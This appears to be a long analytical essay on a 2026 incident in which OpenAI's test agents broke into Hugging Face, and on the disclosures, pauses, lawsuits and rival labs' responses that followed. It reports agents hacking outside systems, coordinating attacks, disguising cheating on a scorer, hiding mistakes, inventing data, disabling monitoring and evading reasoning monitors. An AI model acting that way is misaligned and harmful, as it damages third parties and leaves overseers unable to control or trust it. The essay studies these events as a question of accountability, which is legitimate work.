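People outside OpenAI learned about its incidents gradually between July and November 2026, some from the company and others from a victim, journalists and a state government. Laboratory participants, by contrast, learned at once what their partner had done and had no reason to doubt it. The source of each fact matters because a developer gives people a reason to believe its next report by disclosing its own failures, but not by merely confirming what others have found.

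### The attack and the first accounts of it

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

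At first, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible either. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July set off an investigation. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

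Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack, and OpenAI volunteered its own part in it. An opportunistic developer might have done the same, since a police investigation could have led to OpenAI anyway. Still, OpenAI admitted its role a day after discovering it, when it could have waited to see what Hugging Face could prove. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that day that he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

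OpenAI's first account made the company look slightly better than it should have. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true, but the company's August report dates the discovery to 19 July, three days after the announcement by the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI also thought at first that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could disguise their cheating. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, so the mistake does not indicate dishonesty, but it does suggest that a developer's account from the first week deserves less weight than a later one.

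More details emerged over the next five weeks. On 28 July, OpenAI said its models had also used exposed credentials to get into one account on each of four other services. On 5 August, its staff told a security conference about the message board the agents had improvised. On 26 August, OpenAI published its full report alongside the one by METR and Redwood, who found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board had joined the attack. Axios reports that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

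In its 26 August report, OpenAI also first disclosed that on-call staff had let the tests continue after an alert in June. The company itself therefore supplied some of the best evidence that it had been careless, though it did so in the same week that Alabama's attorney general demanded documents, which would have made concealment riskier.

The outside investigators worked on OpenAI's terms. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that they spent six days on the company's premises and that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry, and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets. Forlini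 points out that OpenAI's own report left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

### What came out after August

From September, other people increasingly set the pace:

- Early September: Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had reported it.
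- 16 September: OpenAI published six further incidents, the earliest from October 2025, along with rules for future disclosure. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe models that hid mistakes, invented data, looked for access keys without permission and uploaded files to the public internet.
- 25 September: OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.
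- Mid-October: OpenAI added four cases, which brought its public list to 19. In one of them, a model got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that OpenAI had learned of three of the four only in August or September, though all of them happened in June.
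- 16 November: California sued OpenAI and revealed that the company had told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

OpenAI's public list in October covered fewer than a quarter of California's 80 cases, even if all 19 listed cases are among them. The overlap may be smaller, because the list includes cases in which a model hid a mistake but did not escape from anything. OpenAI had warned in September that its list was not comprehensive.

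The eighty incidents also amount to fewer than eighty separate pieces of evidence about the company's type, because a single flaw can produce many incidents. Most of the 19 listed cases date from May or June, when OpenAI's monitoring had the same gaps. The later incidents should count for more, because they happened after OpenAI had announced improvements. In September a model in training reached the internet again, and on 6 October an automated grader, an AI model that OpenAI uses to mark the work of other models, tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

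### OpenAI's reading and its critics'

OpenAI describes a competence failure. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient security controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected. OpenAI adds that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, which may have taught them to try it again. The company already had a system for monitoring what its models write as they reason, but used it only on many training runs and not on the July tests.

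Some critics accept that the failure was one of competence but think it was worse than OpenAI admits. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents, which would make the speed of AI progress a poor excuse.

California's allegations, which no court has tested, describe an integrity failure at OpenAI. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta, the state's attorney general, blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry and, as KPBS reports, of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI responds that every major AI laboratory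 has had this problem. It says it published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI says it missed the signs. If it instead ignored them while promising constant oversight, its conduct would resemble the lies that, in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment, did lasting damage to trust.

The missing monitoring could have been a mistake or a defection. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A large company can easily fail to extend a good tool to every team. But monitoring also costs money. The safeguards OpenAI introduced in August add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of its training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If leaders heard the researchers' advice and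 rejected it to save money or go faster, this was a defection. Internal messages might settle the question, but the public has seen few of them so far.

The evidence of an integrity failure is stronger for the German wiki than for the July attack. OpenAI knew about the wiki and decided not to disclose it, so ignorance can't explain its silence. Its reason had some merit, since publishing every odd act by a model would make the serious ones harder to notice. But OpenAI made the decision itself, and the decision served its own interests. Outsiders who learn of such a decision should be less willing to take the company's silence as a sign that nothing went wrong, even if they still believe what it says.

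### A warning that leaders did see

Before the mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's staff had seen a warning in the attacker's use of ChatGPT, but the company's leaders decided not to call the police. OpenAI later apologised and changed its rule on when to alert the police. British Columbia has since sued the company for failing to report the attacker's violent activity, according to *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, from the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt.

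In July, by OpenAI's account, the warning never reached the people who could have acted on it. At Tumbler Ridge it did, so the company could not blame poor communication. The decision not to call the police was still not necessarily an integrity failure, because the leaders may have weighed privacy against danger in good faith and got it wrong. Calling the police about a customer would have cost OpenAI little, so greed is not an obvious motive, and a company that reports users too readily will expose many harmless people to the police.

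Many people will still find this harder to forgive than a technical failure, because someone saw the warning and decided not to call. Apologising was probably better than denial, which can help only while the facts are in doubt, and nobody disputed that the leaders had decided against a call. By changing the rule, OpenAI went further than apologising, because it admitted that the old rule had been wrong. Outsiders could also check whether it followed the new rule, but only if they knew about future warnings.

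### The August pause

OpenAI has publicly shown restraint three times since the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company cited "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. The extra 20 per cent of computing may cost more than the two-week pause because it is ongoing.

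By pausing, OpenAI risked falling behind its rival Anthropic at a bad time. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic had just said that it did not need to pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. But even a company acting only out of self-interest would probably have paused, for fear of another break-in before the share sale. OpenAI had also judged that its next model, Astra, posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune notes that the company's written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing in such a case, so continuing would have broken a published promise while investigators were watching.

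OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The pause for Astra is better evidence that the company is careful if it would have paused without any scandal. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have, because they learned of the attack and of Astra's abilities within a few weeks of each other. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI also described its framework, written largely in 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI may be right, but when a developer rewrites a promise as it starts to limit what the developer can do, it is harder for anyone to judge whether the developer keeps its promises.

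OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers on 3 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that day that OpenAI had to be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when it was not confident enough in safety.

### The September pause

In September, one of OpenAI's models in training reached the internet and contacted another company's chatbot. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI used a great deal of computing power to run agents that looked for ways out of its training environments, and that they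 found weaknesses in almost every service connecting those environments to the outside. When training resumed, OpenAI cut its most advanced models off from the internet and said it would keep them offline until it had adequate safeguards.

This pause was shorter than the August one but may reveal more. OpenAI itself found the escape, and an opportunistic company might have quietly repaired the fault and kept training. That would have been risky, though, because the chatbot's owner might have noticed, state officials were already asking for records, and Pachocki had made his promise only 17 days before the pause began.

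OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training its models three weeks earlier. During those weeks, anyone who saw the pause as a sign of care was giving the company credit for a pause that had already ended. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. On 22 October, METR and Redwood had announced that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

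### The model that never came out

In late September OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at reporting what work it had done. Customers waited nearly two months for a replacement, while Anthropic competed for the same business. OpenAI has put off its public listing until next year, but Bloomberg does not give safety as the reason.

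An opportunist would also have had a commercial motive here. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product for a bank or a law firm, regardless of any danger to others. But companies often release flawed software and fix it later, so some opportunists would surely have gone ahead.

Invented numbers can illustrate how far all three acts should move a sceptic who starts with a 0.2 probability that OpenAI is careful. Suppose 90 per cent of opportunists would have paused in August, 90 per cent would have paused in September, and 70 per cent would have shelved the model. If these decisions were independent, 57 per cent of opportunists would have done all three, and the sceptic's probability rises to 0.31. But the same investigations and fear of another break-in lay behind every decision, so repeated restraint adds little evidence beyond a single act. If the 70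 per cent who would have shelved the model would also have paused both times, the probability rises only to 0.26.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the disclosure deadlines

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety document on how the new model compares with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. According to that document, the two are about level on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but the new one is more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 for two weaknesses, one of them in honest reporting. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be better than GPT-6.1, which outsiders never saw.

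GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI had extended that monitoring after July as one of its main safeguards. In thezvi's view, monitors that watch both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch an escape attempt for now, but OpenAI does not seem to have a plan for when they can't. He gives the company credit for publishing unflattering results plainly.

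If a developer withholds a model because of a fault and then sells a successor with much the same fault, the earlier restraint looks more like a delay. The delay may not have hurt OpenAI's technical position. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claims that its model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost.

OpenAI's September disclosure rules are another promise that outsiders can check. OpenAI must disclose a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer, and Fried and Sabin report no fixed limit for them. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face attack would have counted as a complex case. The fixed deadlines therefore apply mainly to the cases that harm outsiders least.

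The record since then is mixed. The incident of 6 October was on the public list by 16 October, at most eight business days later, which is within the 12-day limit and may have been within the six-day one. The cases published in mid-October took longer. If OpenAI had found any of them in August, it took more than 12 business days to publish them, even counting only from the day it announced the rules. This may not have broken the rules, since cases involving third parties can go on the slow track. But OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, so outsiders can't tell whether a delay reflects a slow investigation or a missed deadline. Under the framework, employees who think OpenAI is wrongly keeping an incident quiet can appeal only to senior leadership.

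### Causes in a single case

OpenAI can establish some of the technical causes by rerunning events with one thing changed. It built a test of how often its model compromised computer systems during the July tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both findings support the view that missing safeguards made the attack possible. However, OpenAI ran these checks itself. It had also improved its monitors with hindsight, so the monitors may do less well against a new incident.

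The reasons for OpenAI's conduct are harder to establish, but the order of events provides some evidence. After Reuters reported on the German wiki, OpenAI said it would develop criteria for disclosing activity that fell short of a security breach, and it published them within weeks. The report very probably led OpenAI to act sooner, even if the company was already considering such criteria. The reasons for the pauses are less clear because OpenAI faced several pressures at once.

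The causes of the public's reaction are hard to separate because the attack, the confession, two pauses, a major product launch, a series of further incidents and a lawsuit all fell within about four months. A customer who left in October might have done so because of the attack, the discovery that OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki, or a cheaper rival. Separating these causes would take customers who heard about only one of them, or a second developer that had a similar accident and handled it differently.

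## Case record: how governments responded

When governments stop trusting a developer, they leave a clearer record than customers do. Officials date their demands and usually give reasons, and some of those who pursued OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 had dealt with the company before July. If trusting a developer means relying on it without checking, a subpoena is about as direct a sign of lost trust as an outsider can find. Other acts are harder to interpret. A legislature can impose a duty on every developer without trusting any of them less, and a prosecutor who never trusted a company may sue it because an incident has given him a case.

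By mid-November, the main actions in North America had reached these stages:

| Who acted | What they did | About the July attack? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of state attorneys general | Demanded information from OpenAI | Yes | Demand made in August |
| Senate subcommittee | Sent OpenAI 16 questions | Yes | Answers due 1 October |
| Federal Trade Commission | Opened an industry-wide investigation | Partly | Demanded documents and testimony; no formal action by 4 November |
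| Eight states | Sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users | No | Filed 14 October |
| California | Sued OpenAI | Yes | Filed 16 November; no ruling |
| British Columbia | Sued OpenAI over a school shooting | No | Filed |

### Requests for information

State attorneys general were among the first to ask questions. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a press release from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, attributes the July attack to an experimental model that OpenAI had "released". But OpenAI was testing the model internally, and the company never intended it for the public, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The error matters because a rule about releasing models would not have covered the July tests.

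Members of Congress asked OpenAI for more information but received little. House members asked for the company's internal incident logs by 24 August, and it handed over some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a six-page letter with 16 questions.

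OpenAI cites the outside review by METR and Redwood Research as evidence of its openness, but the review also gave Senator Hawley grounds for his inquiry. He objected that the reviewers could not query the internal model behind 95 per cent of the attack activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Representative Greg Casar complained that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the records. The review, conducted on OpenAI's terms, made the facts of the attack more credible but did not satisfy either politician.

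Hawley also claimed more than the review had established. He wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue, but MeriTalk notes that the reviewers did not determine when the company found out. OpenAI's August report describes a June alert that is better evidence for his claim, but the alert shows only that some employees knew something.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone furthest among federal bodies. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of about 50 pages each, seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency can use these documents to compare what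 a developer promised with what it did. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic also covers METR. The agency may only want the records METR holds. But if officials also doubt reviewers such as METR, a developer can't regain their trust by hiring reviewers. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that, as of 4 November, the FTC had accused neither OpenAI nor Anthropic of breaking the law.

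Australia also held a hearing on 6 October, and the European Commission sent requests for information. Australia had a direct interest because California alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

### California's suit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company in San Francisco Superior Court. One of the two claims in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that the company misled people about how safely it tested its models and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

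California's other claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The nuisance claim depends on danger to the public, so California could win it even if OpenAI was honest but made mistakes. The state could also win under the Unfair Competition Law by showing that the conduct was unfair, without proving deception. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape, which leaves open whether the company lacked integrity or competence. If OpenAI loses, outsiders will need to check the court's findings before concluding that the company was dishonest.

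The allegation about honesty rests on the contrast between OpenAI's assurances of constant oversight and its decision to test a model without the protections its public products have. Testing this way is not deceptive in itself, since a developer may need to learn what a model can do without those protections. California also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and pressed on despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. This allegation is more damaging, because doing so for the sake of speed would be a defection.

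No court has tested any of this, and some of the state's statements need careful reading. In the complaint, the state says OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI credited an internal alert in its August report. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and The Vanguard USA quotes his office as counting "at least 80 cyber incidents". The number comes from OpenAI's count of losses of control, which, as IBTimes UK points out, are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. As a prosecutor, Bonta also has an interest in how people classify these events.

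The state also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September and sued less than seven weeks later. In that time, according to the complaint, OpenAI supplied public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the company had not answered its "detailed questions" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

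A sparse reply to a subpoena is weak evidence of whether a developer is careful, because even a careful company that expects a lawsuit will let its lawyers decide what to disclose. But an attorney general who asks for the full list of incidents and gets blog posts must still either take the company's word for the rest or go to court.

California built part of its case from OpenAI's own disclosures. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that disclosing problems will hurt them. The obstruction allegation gives them a reason not to conceal problems, so their response depends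 largely on whether courts and regulators punish concealment more heavily than admitted failures.

The financial penalty might be trivial. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. But the state could argue for a much higher count, and it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

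The orders to change OpenAI's practices could matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that they would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If a court enforced such an order, outsiders would have less need to rely on OpenAI's character, just as they would if a penalty were large enough to make even an opportunist careful.

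OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that all the leading AI laboratories have found. This is a reasonable point about the attack itself, since an accident that careful developers also have reveals little about any one of them. But other companies' accidents have no bearing on the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its testing. Bonta said in September that his office was looking at Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

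### Rules for every developer

President Trump, by contrast, wrote in late September that he would "only encourage AI". On 29 September, he gathered AI executives at the White House, where their companies signed a voluntary pledge to put in place safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks and the creation of chemical weapons. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that they also agreed to call AI "superintelligence", the president's preferred term.

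Two months after the attack, the White House was still willing to rely on developers' promises. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from the signatures about which developers are careful, because an opportunistic developer gives up little by signing. No law enforces the accord, but it does provide for outside auditors, who could make it more informative if they were free to publish their findings.

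The FTC's investigation became public the next day (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). It conflicts less with Trump's promise to encourage AI than it seems to, because he wrote in the same post that the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". His administration opposes new rules for developers but is prepared to use existing law against them.

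FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objects to treating AI systems as if they were people. According to Infobae, he has argued that logs show them carrying out instructions, not acting on their own. Bonta, a Democrat, likewise dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. Officials from both parties therefore hold developers responsible for what their agents do, even when nobody at the company ordered it.

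A task force that Trump created and Ferguson co-chairs came closest to imposing a new federal duty. Infobae reports that it ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, after OpenAI and Anthropic had been slow to do so in some cases. The order is modest, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. But the order removes the option of staying silent, which OpenAI had used to its own advantage after the German wiki incident. Because it also applies to developers that have never hidden anything, the order doesn't show that officials distrust any particular one.

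Much of the state legislation of 2026 can't be a response to the attack, because lawmakers were already working on Illinois's SB 315 and California's AI-auditing bills before July. The attack may have won some of these bills extra votes. Amendments that tightened a bill after July, or legislators who changed sides, would be better evidence of that than the date a bill passed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Mother Jones in July that the laws states do manage to pass largely call for companies to write a safety plan and follow it. Such a law lets the developer decide what to promise, though it can make breaking the promise illegal.

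The most drastic proposal came afterwards, in September, when Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Casar is sponsoring the House version. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements the same week. Congress has a poor record of acting on such proposals. The Associated Press's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in 2024 a bipartisan group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards, and that Congress did little to follow up.

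### Conduct before and after July

Bonta offers the best comparison because he dealt with OpenAI both before and after the attack. In September 2025, he and Delaware's attorney general told the company they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Later that month, he said a talk with Altman had left him "encouraged", according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

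Bonta then cleared OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, in return for a binding agreement. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), published in the newsletter Shopifreaks, relays a POLITICO report that the agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model. So even in 2025 Bonta required more than OpenAI's assurances, though he left much of the checking to a committee inside the company. A year later he was demanding records himself and alleging in court that OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

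The suit is also more telling because California risked more by suing than a state with no AI companies would have. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. But Bonta doesn't have to balance the budget, and he is an elected official at a time of public alarm about AI. Campaigners had also been pressing him to revisit his agreement with OpenAI since the spring, before the attack became public.

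The FTC's investigation of OpenAI is weaker evidence of a change of mind. A person with knowledge of the inquiry told The New York Times (in a report carried by The Indian Express) that the agency had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The agency had also sent OpenAI a 20-page letter in 2023, under President Biden, with questions about security and personal data. The attack may explain why the investigation sped up and grew, but not why it began.

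Politics may partly explain where the government directed its scrutiny. Anthropic warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and the FTC demanded testimony from its executives the same day it pitched them. Curi writes that the administration's focus on the company appears to confirm the warning. However, OpenAI received similar demands for documents, and an FTC spokesperson said that people at other companies had also received demands to testify.

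Several lawsuits would probably have come without the July attack, so comparing the number of lawsuits before and after July would overstate its effect. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June over ChatGPT's risks to the public. Its claims include public nuisance and deceptive practices (PPC Land, 2026), so California's legal theory was already in use before the attack. The eight states that sued in October allege that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice. British Columbia's case is about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

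Only California's suit, Hawley's inquiry and the attorneys general's August demand depend on the attack. Even these could reflect opportunity as much as lost trust, since a widely discussed attack gives an ambitious official a reason to act. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027 and gain the power to issue subpoenas, as The Straits Times reports in *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records*. If they take up Hawley's questions, the inquiry will have survived a change of party, which would be a small sign that it reflects more than opportunity. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, has already asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models themselves.

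## Case record: how rival laboratories responded

Rival laboratories can judge OpenAI's July accident better than most officials can, and they have more at stake in how the public judges it. Customers who leave OpenAI may go to Anthropic, Google or Meta, so those companies have a reason to present themselves as safer. But they also have a reason to protect the industry's reputation, because customers and legislators might instead conclude that every AI developer is dangerous.

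### Two incentives after someone else's accident

A company that wants to look safer would emphasise the contrast by advertising its own safeguards, making promises its rival would find hard to match, and keeping quiet about its own similar accidents unless they were likely to come out anyway. A company that wants to protect the shared reputation would avoid comparisons, describe the accident as a problem for the whole industry, and propose standards for everybody. Tirole's model of collective reputation suggests that sharing a reputation matters most to companies that outsiders can't easily tell apart.

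The laboratories had avoided comparisons before. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in August 2025, OpenAI stressed that the purpose was to understand general tendencies, not to rank the models by safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition over safety can raise everyone's standards. In a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. thezvi worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

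A laboratory that admits an accident of its own weakens its contrast with OpenAI, and it helps OpenAI by suggesting that careful developers have such accidents too. The admission may also make the laboratory look honest, and an opportunistic laboratory may confess simply because it expects someone to find out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory loses 10 units of trust if it confesses and 30 if it is caught hiding the accident. If the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, staying silent loses it 6 units on average, so an opportunist says nothing. Once a rival's scandal has reporters and testers looking for similar cases, the chance might rise to 50 per cent. The average loss from silence is then 15 units, so the opportunist confesses.

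### Who spoke first

Anthropic was the first rival laboratory to respond, on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems.

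Meta disclosed its own test incidents on 5 August. Google did so only around 19 September, two months after OpenAI and after a press report. By the end of November, all four companies had reported that models being tested did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. Some of the models had reached the internet and broken into websites, so far without serious consequences.

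Anthropic may have had little choice about speaking publicly. On 29 July Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August and said Irregular had reported related incidents involving other laboratories, which OpenAI did not name. If Anthropic was one of them, Irregular already knew what had happened, and laboratories that share a tester can't count on keeping incidents private.

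Because Anthropic ran the tests in April, it is also unclear how long it had known about the incidents before announcing them. It may have found them by searching old records after a rival's accident, in which case it did more than it had to by publishing them. It may also have known since April and waited until a bigger scandal would absorb the attention. The date of the announcement is consistent with both explanations. The first account was also incomplete, or soon out of date, as Reuters reported in early September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

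OpenAI's post of 4 August fits the shared-reputation incentive better than the other incentive. It also covered 19 occasions on which models went beyond what testers intended during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI reported that its own model was responsible for two of these and another laboratory's models for the rest. A reader would conclude that the problem was widespread, without OpenAI having to accuse anyone by name.

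### From a dropped pledge to a call for slower development

Anthropic had weakened its own promise to pause before any of this happened. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If Anthropic carries on, outsiders therefore learn less than they would have before, because the company may have broken its policy or may have judged that its lead was too small.

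After the summer's incidents, Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In mid-August, when OpenAI announced its own pause, Anthropic had said that it did not need one. The two statements may be compatible, since a company can suspend some training environments and still keep training its models. But if the suspension had already begun by mid-August, the earlier statement made the two companies' responses look more different than they were.

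On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman agreed with the essay's call and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported a slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

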